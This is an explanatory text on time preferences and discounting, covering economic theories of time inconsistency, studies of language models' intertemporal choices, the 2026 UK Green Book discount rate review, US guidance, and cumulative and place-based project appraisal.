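The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of time inconsistency in 1955. It arises when the weight of an outcome does not shrink by the same proportion with each step of delay, so a constant discount factor cannot cause it. With a factor of γ per day, the task is worth γ(−6 + 10γ) today and −6 + 10γ tomorrow, and these values have the same sign for any γ above 0. A person with γ = 0.9 accepts the task on both days. One with γ = 0.5 rejects it on both, and is therefore impatient but not inconsistent.

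The example is a case of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives outcomes the weights 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on, here with β = 1/2 and γ = 1. David Laibson proposed this function in the 1990s. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, most behavioural economists have adopted it as their model of impulsiveness, more for mathematical convenience than because it fits experience.

What happens next depends on whether people foresee their own change of mind. Suppose the task also needs materials that cost 1 today.

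- A naive planner expects to do the task, so the materials seem worth buying (−1 + 2 = +1). Tomorrow the planner skips the task and has wasted the money.
- A sophisticated planner foresees this and buys nothing.
- A committed planner also foresees it, and promises to pay a friend 2 if the task is not finished tomorrow. Skipping the task then costs 2 and doing it costs only 1, so the planner does it.

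| Planner | Buys materials | Does the task | Value as seen today | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | No | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Committed | Yes | Yes | +1 | +3 |

A naive planner that could do the task on any day would put it off for ever, because doing it tomorrow would always look better than doing it today. A sophisticated planner avoids wasted preparation, but in this example only a planner that can commit gets the task done.

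People can also keep to a plan without commitment. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* objects that several theories rely on removing the tempting option just before the moment of choice, and argues that a satisfactory theory must also explain how people resist a temptation they are looking at.

Narrow bracketing can help with self-control. A writer with a weekly target can skip today's pages and plan to catch up on Thursday, then make the same excuse on Wednesday. A writer with a daily target who skips today's pages misses the target today. If the task takes effort worth 6 and brings a benefit of 10 later, as before, an immediate disappointment worth more than 1 is enough to get the pages written. Koch and Nafziger (2016) study how people control themselves by setting such goals and keeping separate mental accounts of their progress. However, a daily target prevents the writer from moving work from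 a bad day to a good one.

### Rules and discretion

A government can face time inconsistency even if it discounts at a constant rate and its aims never change. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that this happens whenever people act on what they expect the government to do later.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose people would gain 2 by building houses there, floods would do 8 worth of damage to the houses, and a dam to prevent the damage would cost the government 5. The best outcome is that nobody builds. Once the houses exist, though, the government saves 3 by building the dam. People foresee this, so they build, and society ends up with 2 − 5 = −3. If the government could bind itself never to build the dam, people would compare a gain of 2 with a loss of 8 and live elsewhere.

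Once the houses are there, building the dam is the right decision, but a policy of building dams when they are needed is worse than a policy of refusing. A planner who applies Bellman's principle and treats the houses as a given part of the state will miss this problem. The method would work if earlier events did not depend on expectations about later decisions, but here the houses exist only because people expected a dam. Kydland and Prescott made the same argument about central banks, which may be tempted to create surprise inflation to reduce unemployment. Once people expect this, prices rise faster and unemployment is no lower. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow announced rules that are hard to change, rather than choose the best action case by case.

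The main objection is that rules fail in cases that nobody foresaw. A landslide might divert the river towards an old town that had always been safe, and a strict ban on dams would then allow 8 in damage to save the 5 that a dam would cost. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows a rule to list exceptions, such as towns that existed before the ban, so the objection applies only to unforeseen events. A general exception for emergencies would cover those, but if officials can invoke it easily, people will expect a dam and build on the flood plain.

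Which is better depends on how common and how serious unforeseen cases are. In the example, the rule saves 3 in the ordinary case, so it is worth having unless its failures in unforeseen cases lose more than 3 on average.

### One agent serving people with different discount factors

An agent can also be inconsistent when it combines several preferences that are each consistent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

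| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. Today, play scores 0.5 and work scores 0.3, so the agent plays. For tomorrow, discounting reduces play to 0.25 and work to 0.27, so the agent plans to work. But the next day it repeats the calculation, play again scores 0.5, and it postpones work again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

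Pitis proves that no ordinary reward function can avoid this in general. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are coherent under uncertainty and dynamically consistent, meaning that what the agent wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two plans if they are equally good on every objective.

Coherence and the condition on indifference imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with fixed weights. After one step, discounting turns the future part of this sum into w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Consistency requires the future part to be γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂), with a single discount factor γ. The two expressions match for all plans only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ, so if the objectives have different discount factors, at least one of the requirements must fail.

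Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem. Pitis shows that one extra number for each objective is enough. In the example, the agent can record how far each objective's weight has fallen since the plan began. On the second day it then compares 0.25 for play with 0.27 for work, and works as planned.

This restores consistency, but the plan comes to depend almost entirely on the more patient objective. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of its original level. If the objectives belong to different generations, people born later who care about their own near future would have little influence on a plan that began before their birth. Pitis therefore also proposes a scheme that gives up some consistency to treat generations more equally.

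Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study the same difficulty with several people, each with their own discount factor. In their example, Alice and Bob jointly own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs them $1 million each that year and earns them $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted totals in millions of dollars.

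| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand now | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Expand after one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| Expand after two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| Expand after three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never expand | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to, but the sum is highest if they wait exactly two years. An agent that looks only at the hotel's present state cannot follow this plan, because the hotel is the same in the first year as in the third. If the agent recalculated the best plan every year, it would always decide to wait two more years and never expand. Expanding at random, with a probability of one quarter each year, gives an average sum of about 13.7, which is better than expanding now or never but worse than waiting two years.

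Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always a plan that achieves the highest sum using only the current state and the number of steps so far. An algorithm can find this plan efficiently as long as the discount factors are not extremely close together. Using only the current state makes the result worse, and finding the best plan of that kind is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large problems.

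### Time preferences of language models

Language models now advise people who differ in patience, and researchers have started to measure the time preferences that the models themselves display. These measurements record which options a trained model picks in a questionnaire, and are different from the discount factor in a training algorithm. A patient answer therefore does not show that the model plans far ahead when it acts.

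Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small models a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Under the usual formula, a reward after D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its full amount, so a higher k means more impatience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in a month worth about $72 today. The models had values below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people did.

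That result changed when the researchers had the models write out their reasoning first. A model with 4 billion parameters became more impatient, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

Another test checked whether models take deadlines into account. The prompts offered a choice of $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline of one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The main model in the study, a small version of Qwen3, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended largely on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Without a deadline, the model's preference didn't change when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so an evaluator who ran only that version would have called the model consistent.

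The team ran the deadline test on 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, gave the sensible answer 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple either-or rule that broke down at longer deadlines. Larger models are better at this task, but a model can score highly using a rule that works only within the range of the test.

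A model's choices between earlier and later rewards also depend on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far these choices shift between prompts that emphasise the future and prompts that emphasise the present. Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. A user can therefore make such an assistant more patient by asking, but cannot rely on it to infer how patient the user is.

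Studies of risky choices suggest that wording and mood can have even larger effects. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning made models' choices more consistent but also more sensitive to emotional prompts. Models told to feel mild fear never gambled.

Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on choices described as either gains or losses. The models made the safe choice 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording. Tversky and Kahneman had found a 50-point gap when they asked people about a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as 400 people dying. Neither study of language models shows that time preferences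 shift by as much, but both are a reason to vary the wording before treating a measured discount rate as a property of the model.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to set a model's time preference directly, by adding a pattern of numbers to the small Qwen3 model's internal activity while it was running. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse. They tested the method on only one model.

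## How welfare economics weighs the future

A government that builds a flood barrier pays most of the cost within a few years, while people may benefit from it for a century. To compare the two, public appraisers use a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce the weight of future costs and benefits. It serves the same purpose as the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning, but economists have a theory of what its value should be.

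### The Ramsey rule

The theory goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on national saving. Suppose total welfare is a weighted sum of each year's well-being, which depends on consumption per person, c. The weight is multiplied by 1/(1+δ) for each year of delay. Economists call δ (delta) the rate of pure time preference. It measures impatience, a preference for having the same well-being sooner.

An extra pound also benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Economists usually assume that its value is proportional to 1/c^μ, where c is the person's consumption and μ (mu) is the elasticity of marginal utility. A person who consumes twice as much gains half as much from an extra pound if μ is 1, and a quarter as much if μ is 2.

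Now suppose the government takes £1 from people this year and returns £(1+r) next year, when consumption will have grown by a fraction g. Welfare stays the same if

1/c^μ = [(1+r)/(1+δ)] × 1/[c(1+g)]^μ

Cancelling c^μ and rearranging gives 1+r = (1+δ)(1+g)^μ. For small percentages this is very close to

r = δ + μg

This is the Ramsey rule. A safe project raises welfare if it returns more than r a year, so r is the social discount rate.

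The two terms reflect different reasons for discounting. With a positive δ, the well-being of later people counts for less. The term μg leaves the weight on their well-being unchanged but reflects the expectation that they will be richer and so gain less from each pound. At 2 per cent growth, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as people do today. With μ = 1, an extra pound is then worth 14 per cent as much to them. If consumption were expected to shrink, μg would be negative and would make a later pound count for more.

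Until autumn 2026 the UK government used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, based on δ = 0.5 per cent, μ = 1 and g = 2 per cent, plus 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe (Freeman and Groom, 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*).

### From a yearly rate to a planning horizon

A discount rate of r a year corresponds to a yearly discount factor of γ = 1/(1+r). At 3.5 per cent, γ is about 0.966 and the planning horizon is about 30 years.

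| Rate | Yearly γ | Planning horizon | Present value of £1 million due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.935 | 15 years | £1,150 |
| 3.5% | 0.966 | 30 years | £32,000 |
| 3% | 0.971 | 34 years | £52,000 |
| 2% | 0.980 | 51 years | £138,000 |

Halving the discount rate from 7 to 3.5 per cent makes a benefit 100 years away worth about 28 times as much today, so a difference of one or two percentage points can determine whether a government acts on a long-term problem.

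The conversion holds when the reward is an amount of money. If the reward measured people's well-being, it would already reflect the fact that an extra pound benefits people less when they are richer, and γ would only have to account for δ. At δ = 0.5 per cent, that gives a γ of 0.995 and a horizon of about 200 years. Using the 0.966 from public appraisal for such an agent would allow for economic growth twice.

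### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The economist Nicholas Stern took nearly the same view in a 2006 review of climate change for the UK government. He set δ at 0.1 per cent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. With μ = 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, the discount rate was 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied in 2007 with a model that used δ = 1.5 per cent, μ = 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, which gave a rate of about 5.5 per cent. Preventing a climate loss of £1 million in 100 years is worth up to £249,000 today at Stern's rate, but only £4,700 at Nordhaus's.

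Impatience accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his rate would still have been 4.1 per cent and the loss worth about £18,000. Most of the disagreement is about how much richer people in the future will be and how much less a pound will matter to them.

The case for a δ near zero rests on two premises. The first is that a person's date of birth does not affect how much their well-being matters. At δ = 1.5 per cent, suffering a century from now counts for 23 per cent as much as the same suffering today. The second is that market interest rates cannot establish what δ should be, because people not yet born cannot lend or borrow, so the rates reflect how people now alive trade off their own present and future consumption.

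Critics reply that a near-zero δ demands absurd sacrifices. The economist Partha Dasgupta applied Stern's values to a simple economy without technical progress, where capital earns 4 per cent. If people save a share s of their income, consumption grows by 4s per cent a year. The Ramsey rule then gives 4 = 0.1 + 4s, so people should save 97.5 per cent of their income. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1 per cent of consumption every year for ever, starting in 200 years. With Stern's values, it would be worth giving up 56 per cent of one year's consumption now to prevent it. With δ at 1.5 per cent and μ still 1, the figure would be 0.3 per cent.

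Dasgupta's example counts against the choice of μ at least as much as the choice of δ. With μ = 2, the recommended saving rate falls to 49 per cent, and technical progress would lower it further, because later people would become richer without anyone saving for them. Nordhaus's example is harder to answer. A defender of Stern can say that a small loss repeated for ever is enormous, and that the result seems absurd only because nobody can predict the climate so far ahead. But this defence implies that anyone who could make the prediction should accept the result.

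Nordhaus argues first from opportunity cost. A government that spends £10,000 today to prevent £1 million of damage in 100 years earns about 4.7 per cent a year. If it could invest the same money at 5.5 per cent, people in 100 years would have £2.1 million, enough to pay for the damage twice. Nordhaus also argues that a democratic government should use a rate consistent with how its citizens save and invest, rather than impose a philosopher's view of impatience on them.

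The strongest reply is that later people benefit from the alternative investment only if somebody makes it, leaves the proceeds untouched for a century and then hands them over. If the government rejects the project and people spend the £10,000, their descendants suffer the damage and have no fund to compensate them. Money may also be a poor substitute for what they lose. Opportunity cost is a good reason to choose the better of two investments for the future, but it does not show that future people's welfare should count for less.

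"Consistent with markets" is also a vague standard, because markets offer many rates. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 inflation-protected UK government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent a year above inflation, depending on their length. They put the extra return on shares at about 5 per cent. Someone who relies on markets could therefore defend a discount rate of 2 per cent or 7 per cent, depending on how risky they think the public project is.

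### Why uncertainty favours a declining rate

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next century. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. If the right rate is either 1 per cent or 5 per cent for ever, with equal probability, the expected present value of a future £1 million is the average of its present values at the two rates.

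| Delay | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £905,000 | £614,000 | £760,000 | 2.8% |
| 30 years | £742,000 | £231,000 | £487,000 | 2.4% |
| 100 years | £370,000 | £7,600 | £189,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 years | £137,000 | £58 | £68,000 | 1.4% |

An appraiser who averaged the rates instead would use 3 per cent and value the million due in 100 years at £52,000, less than a third of the correct average. At long delays, almost all of the correct average comes from the 1 per cent case, so the single rate that gives the same value approaches 1 per cent.

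The economist Christian Gollier noticed that the same reasoning seems to give the opposite answer when applied to future values. A pound invested for 100 years grows to £2.70 at 1 per cent or £132 at 5 per cent. The average is £67, which implies a rate of 4.3 per cent, and this rate rises with the length of the investment. Gollier and Weitzman later resolved the puzzle by accounting for how much each pound is worth to its recipients. High returns usually accompany fast economic growth, so the £132 would go to people who are already rich. With less weight on those pounds, both versions lead to a declining rate.

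The result also requires the uncertainty to persist. If the rate were 1 or 5 per cent at random each year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the matching rate would stay at about 2.96 per cent for any delay. Freeman and Groom examined UK consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too brief to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. The only support they found for one was the possibility that the economy moves into a different, long-lasting state of growth. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to fall from 1.5 to 1 per cent over the next century. Their model implies that the risk-free rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and little after that, a flatter decline than the UK had been using.

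A declining schedule of discount rates can make a government inconsistent in the same way as a person who plans to work tomorrow and then puts it off. Suppose the rate is 3 per cent for the first 30 years and 2.5 per cent for the next 45, and a project would cost £100 in year 30 and pay £225 in year 60. Officials planning today would approve it, because the years between the two dates fall in the 2.5 per cent period, and £100 growing at that rate for 30 years reaches only £210. If they apply the same schedule afresh in year 30, those years fall in the 3 per cent period, £100 grows to £243, and they cancel the project. This is time inconsistency only if they have learned nothing in the meantime. If growth has turned out to be fast, a higher rate is a sensible response.

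### The UK review of 2026

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending and regulation. Before 2003, according to HM Treasury, its discount rate was based on the return that the same funds could earn in the private sector. In 2003 the Treasury switched to a rate based on the Ramsey rule and adopted a declining schedule that many other governments copied. In December 2025 it commissioned Freeman and Groom to review the rate, and they reported in June 2026.

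They lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent, because the old figure of 2 per cent was an average for 1949 to 1999. They raised μ to 1.25 and left δ at 0.5 per cent. They also subtracted 0.5 points for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which makes it more valuable to have something put by. The result is

0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 per cent

They rounded this up to 2 per cent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey of stakeholders and other countries' guidance. At this level, the ethical and market approaches give almost the same result for a safe project.

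They then added 1 point for risk, because the benefits of most public projects, such as roads, are largest when the economy is doing well and people need them least. Projects that help in a disaster do so when people are poorer, and with μ = 1.25, an extra pound is worth about a third more to people whose consumption is a fifth lower. For "social insurance" projects, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks, Freeman and Groom therefore recommend subtracting half a point instead of adding one, though only with the Treasury's explicit consent.

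| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Present value of £1 million due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Green Book | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £51,000 |
| Recommended, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78,000 |
| Recommended, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

The adjustment for risk matters more here than the revised Ramsey rule. Replacing the old schedule with the new one raises the value of the distant million by about half, whereas reclassifying a project as social insurance more than quadruples it. The size of the risk adjustment is also less certain, since Freeman and Groom could justify 0.5 percentage points from welfare theory and 1.9 from financial markets, and settled on 1.

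They do not recommend any particular discount rate for effects more than 125 years away. An error of half a percentage point in the rate roughly doubles or halves the value of a benefit 150 years away, so they want appraisers to analyse the effects on welfare explicitly. They recommend the same for nuclear decommissioning and for projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate, g, because a discount rate that assumes a given g cannot be used to judge a project that changes g.

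Freeman and Groom's advice to stop testing how results change with the discount rate is more debatable. The old guidance asked appraisers of very long-term projects to repeat the calculation with δ = 0. They argue that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of welfare, and that appraisers can show fairness between generations separately by listing undiscounted benefits year by year. But the ranges they consider plausible for the four parameters allow a risk-free rate from 0 to 3.1 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, since every parameter would have to be at the end of its range. Still, a minister who sees only one present value will not know how much it depends on judgement.

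The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the headline rate to 3 per cent, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. It published its formal response with the Budget on 28 October. It accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The Treasury also agreed to review the rate every five years.

### The United States

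US federal agencies assess the costs and benefits of regulations using Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, they were to report results at two discount rates. The 7 per cent rate, an estimate of the pre-tax return on private capital, was for rules that displace investment, and the 3 per cent rate was for rules that displace consumption. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default rate of 2 per cent, based on government bond yields, and set lower rates for the distant future.

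President Trump rescinded that version by executive order on 31 January 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, which uses rates of 3 and 7 per cent and lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. The two main rates can lead to opposite conclusions. A rule that costs $10,000 now and prevents $1 million of damage in 100 years passes at 3 per cent, where the benefit is worth $52,000 today, but fails at 7 per cent, where it is worth $1,150. The circular has no rule for deciding which result should prevail, so officials have more discretion than they would under a single rate.

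OMB (2026) publishes separate rates for Circular A-94, which covers federal spending decisions such as whether to lease or buy. For 2026 these run from 3.4 per cent over three years to 4.1 per cent over thirty. They include expected inflation, so they are not comparable with the rates in Circular A-4.

### A low weight and a missing effect

Discounting can make a distant harm look small, but an appraisal that omits the harm gives it no weight at any discount rate. Lowering the rate can then make the decision worse, just as more patience led the reading service to hook its users.

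Suppose a road costs £32 million and saves drivers £1 million worth of time every year for 125 years, but drains a marsh whose flood protection was worth £1.2 million a year. The road does more harm than good every year, so no discount rate could justify it. If the appraisers leave out the marsh, however, their decision depends on the discount rate. On the previous Green Book schedule, the drivers' time has a present value of £29.8 million, so the government rejects the road, and the marsh survives only because the schedule undervalues the road. On the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommend, the present value is £34.7 million, so the government builds the road.

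Freeman and Groom want the discount rate to reflect only delay and risk, with almost everything else corrected in the estimates of costs and benefits. For example, if nature becomes scarcer as people become richer, appraisers should raise the price they put on it each year. Freeman and Groom recommend that, by default, the value of ecosystem services grow as fast as incomes. If incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the present value of a marsh's services then falls by only about 1.5 per cent with each later year. They would also adjust the benefits for inequality. With μ = 1.25, an extra pound for someone with half the average income counts 2.4 times as much as one for someone with the average income.

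For health, the two methods can give nearly the same answer. The previous Green Book discounted health at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.5, on the grounds that a year of healthy life does not become less valuable as people become richer. Freeman and Groom would convert health into money, let its price rise by about 2 per cent a year and apply the standard rate. Under the old guidance, a year of health 30 years away would have kept 64 per cent of its value by the first method and 65 per cent by the second.

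Some people dispute that health should be treated like money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among consultants, Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot save or trade health, and that many would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health in old age. Because both points concern what health is worth at different ages, an appraiser could include them in the price put on health each year, without a special discount rate.

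Correcting the benefits makes the assumptions easier to see, because an official can ask why the price of a marsh rises by 1.5 per cent a year. It also takes more work than changing one number, and is often not done. Freeman and Groom found that UK departments apply weights for inequality inconsistently, and many of the experts they consulted thought the guidance on rising prices was underdeveloped. Some losses have no sensible price because nothing people can buy would replace what is lost. For these, Freeman and Groom suggest setting a target, such as a minimum level of biodiversity, and charging each project the cost of keeping to it.

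## Public planning beyond the single project

An appraiser can use the right discount rate, put a fair price on every effect of a project and still give bad advice, because its value often depends on what happens to other projects. Public bodies usually approve projects one at a time, so a long run of approvals, each sensible by itself, can leave a town or landscape in a state nobody would have chosen.

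### The tyranny of small decisions

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, named this problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example was the local passenger railway. In the 1950s, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line did not earn enough to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had been choosing other transport.

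For example, suppose 10,000 residents would each pay $15 a year to have a train to fall back on when it snows, and the line costs $100,000 a year to run. The line is worth $150,000 a year to them. But each resident rides only twice a year, at $3 a trip, so the railway collects $60,000 and closes the line, which leaves the town $50,000 a year worse off.

Narrow bracketing by individuals does not fully explain the loss. A resident who planned a whole winter's journeys at once would still drive on clear days, because one person's extra fares could not save the line. The residents needed a way to decide together whether to keep the line. The railway could have given them one by selling annual passes at $12 and refusing passengers without a pass. That would have raised $120,000 and left every resident better off.

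Living Economics applies Kahn's argument to cars and mass transit. Markets offer people one journey or one car at a time, and only a government can offer a choice between whole transport systems. Governments often fail to offer that choice because of special interests or a lack of foresight.

The travellers' dismay is weak evidence that closing the Ithaca line was a mistake, since people can regret losing a service they wouldn't have paid enough to keep. If each resident had valued the train at only $8 a year, closing the line would have been right.

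In 1982 the ecologist William Odum extended the idea to the environment. He wrote that hundreds of separate decisions about small tracts destroyed almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had planned it. He attributed the decline of the Florida Everglades to the same process, with canals, roads and retirement villages added one at a time.

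Suppose a marsh of ten plots protects a town from floods. Seven owners apply to build houses, worth £3.5 million a plot, and later three more apply to build clinics, worth £8 million a plot. Filling the first plot adds £1 million of flood damage, filling the second adds £2 million, and so on up to £10 million for the tenth. If officials compare each application with an untouched marsh, they find damage of £1 million every time and approve all ten. Together, the buildings are worth £48.5 million but cause £55 million of flood damage.

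### Keeping a choice open

A town that fills in a marsh may be unable to restore it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that planners will develop land too readily if they ignore the chance to learn more before making an irreversible change.

Suppose developing a site is worth 10 to a town now or 8 later. Preserving it will turn out to be worth either 20 or 0, with equal odds, and the town will learn which before the later date.

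| Choice today | If preservation is worth 20 | If preservation is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, then choose | 20 | 8 | 14 |

In a now-or-never comparison, developing the site and preserving it are each worth 10. Waiting is worth 14, because the town can preserve the site if it proves valuable and develop it if not. Arrow and Fisher called the extra 4 the quasi-option value. It comes entirely from learning, not from a dislike of risk, since the town here cares only about averages. A town that waited but learned nothing could get at most 10, by preserving the site, because developing it late is worth only 8.

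An appraisal that lists only "build" and "do not build" omits this value. A planner who uses the Bellman equation automatically includes it in the value of the undeveloped site.

The advantage of waiting depends on development being hard to reverse. If the town could undo the development and recover the full 20 at a cost of less than 2, it would do better to build first. Waiting also has no advantage if the town can learn only by building, for example by opening a small part of the site to see how the wildlife responds. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a town is flooded after putting off a flood barrier until it knows more about the sea.

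### Assessing cumulative effects and whole plans

In a cumulative-effects assessment, officials add a project's effects to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, instead of using an untouched marsh as the baseline for each one. In the example, they would see that the fourth plot of houses adds £4 million of damage for a gain of £3.5 million, and refuse it. They would still approve the three clinics, which add £4 million, £5 million and £6 million of damage but are worth £8 million each.

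Planners use strategic assessment to evaluate a whole plan before anyone applies to build. A 2001 European Union directive requires it for many public plans and programmes, and planners must examine reasonable alternatives as well as the plan they prefer. For the marsh, the best plan keeps three plots for clinics and allows no houses.

| How officials decide | What they approve | Value of buildings | Flood damage | Net gain |
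|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plot by itself | 7 plots of houses, 3 clinics | £48.5m | £55m | −£6.5m |
| Cumulative effects, in order of application | 3 plots of houses, 3 clinics | £34.5m | £21m | £13.5m |
| One plan for the marsh | 3 clinics | £24m | £6m | £18m |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the baseline. The plan adds a further £4.5 million because it stops the earliest applicants from using up the marsh's capacity. If officials could foresee the clinics when the first builder applied, a good cumulative assessment would reach the same answer without a plan.

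These gains depend on officials acting on what they find, and there is little evidence that they do. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project, but an agency can report serious cumulative harm and approve the project anyway. Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued in 2006 that cumulative assessment in Canada was failing because developers assessed one project at a time, and that it might be doing more harm than good. They favoured assessing whole regions.

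The influence of strategic assessment is hard to measure for a different reason. Planners often revise a draft while they assess it, so nobody sees the plan they would otherwise have adopted. A published assessment that recommends no changes could mean that the process was a formality or that it had already led planners to change the draft.

### Linked investments in the UK

Marsh plots are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, but public investments can also be worth more together, like the village's pump and pipe. UK officials have approached the problem through this second kind of case, following complaints that the Treasury's rules held back investment outside London and the south-east.

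HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that business cases usually address "what is the best way to undertake this project?" and neglect the question of which project an area needs. Transport and housing schemes often reinforce each other, and appraising either alone can miss the joint benefit. Poorer areas lose most from this because they often need several investments at once, although the review found no conclusive evidence that the appraisal method was biased against any region.

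The Treasury's answer was the place-based business case, which covers a set of proposals for one area and sits above the business cases for the individual projects. If the aim is to raise household incomes, for example, analysis might show that the area needs more homes and better transport. One team would then compare options for housing and another would compare options for the station. Each team would justify its project by what it contributes to the area's aims, not by comparing it with projects elsewhere. Officials would measure the whole package against what is likely to happen under existing plans.

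The February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* tells officials to take each project's objectives from the larger programme or portfolio it belongs to. The Treasury also told them not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a set figure. The village pump, for example, has a ratio of zero when appraised alone. But Webster (2026), in *The Green Book 2026*, notes that the edition contained no major new guidance on place and left the matter to pilot schemes.

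HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025: One year on* (2026) describes the four pilots. In Plymouth, officials are trying to get more local benefit from defence spending. In east Birmingham, they are combining investment in health, housing and skills. The Liverpool case is about whether public money for the Liverpool Central area would attract private investment and speed up housebuilding. The Port Talbot case starts with the structural barriers to growth. The Treasury says the work has already brought earlier collaboration and closer alignment between policy and investment. These are changes in how officials work, and a stronger test would be whether a project that fails on its own wins funding as part of a package and then delivers the joint benefit.

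It is too early for that test. On 22 October 2026, in *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up*, the government still said that housing and transport proposals were considered independently of each other. The government published guidance on place-based cases with the Budget six days later.

Councils may also struggle to do the analysis. *Business Cases and Place Based Funding* (2025) examined 134 business cases that local and regional bodies had submitted to three funds. The percentages in Riley's *Place-Based Business Cases* (2026) imply that only 18 of the cases set outputs that were specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited, and only three set outcomes that met the same standard. A council that has not defined the outcome it wants cannot show that two projects together would achieve more of it. Pugh's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed 88 officers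 in 57 UK strategic authorities, and 62 per cent said their organisation had little or no dedicated expertise in business cases or appraisal.

A package can pass appraisal even if one of its parts is not worth its cost. Suppose the village council adds a fountain to the pump and pipe, at a cost of 3 for a benefit of 1. The package still has a net benefit of 2, so it passes, although the village would be better off without the fountain. Officials can catch this by appraising the package with and without each part.

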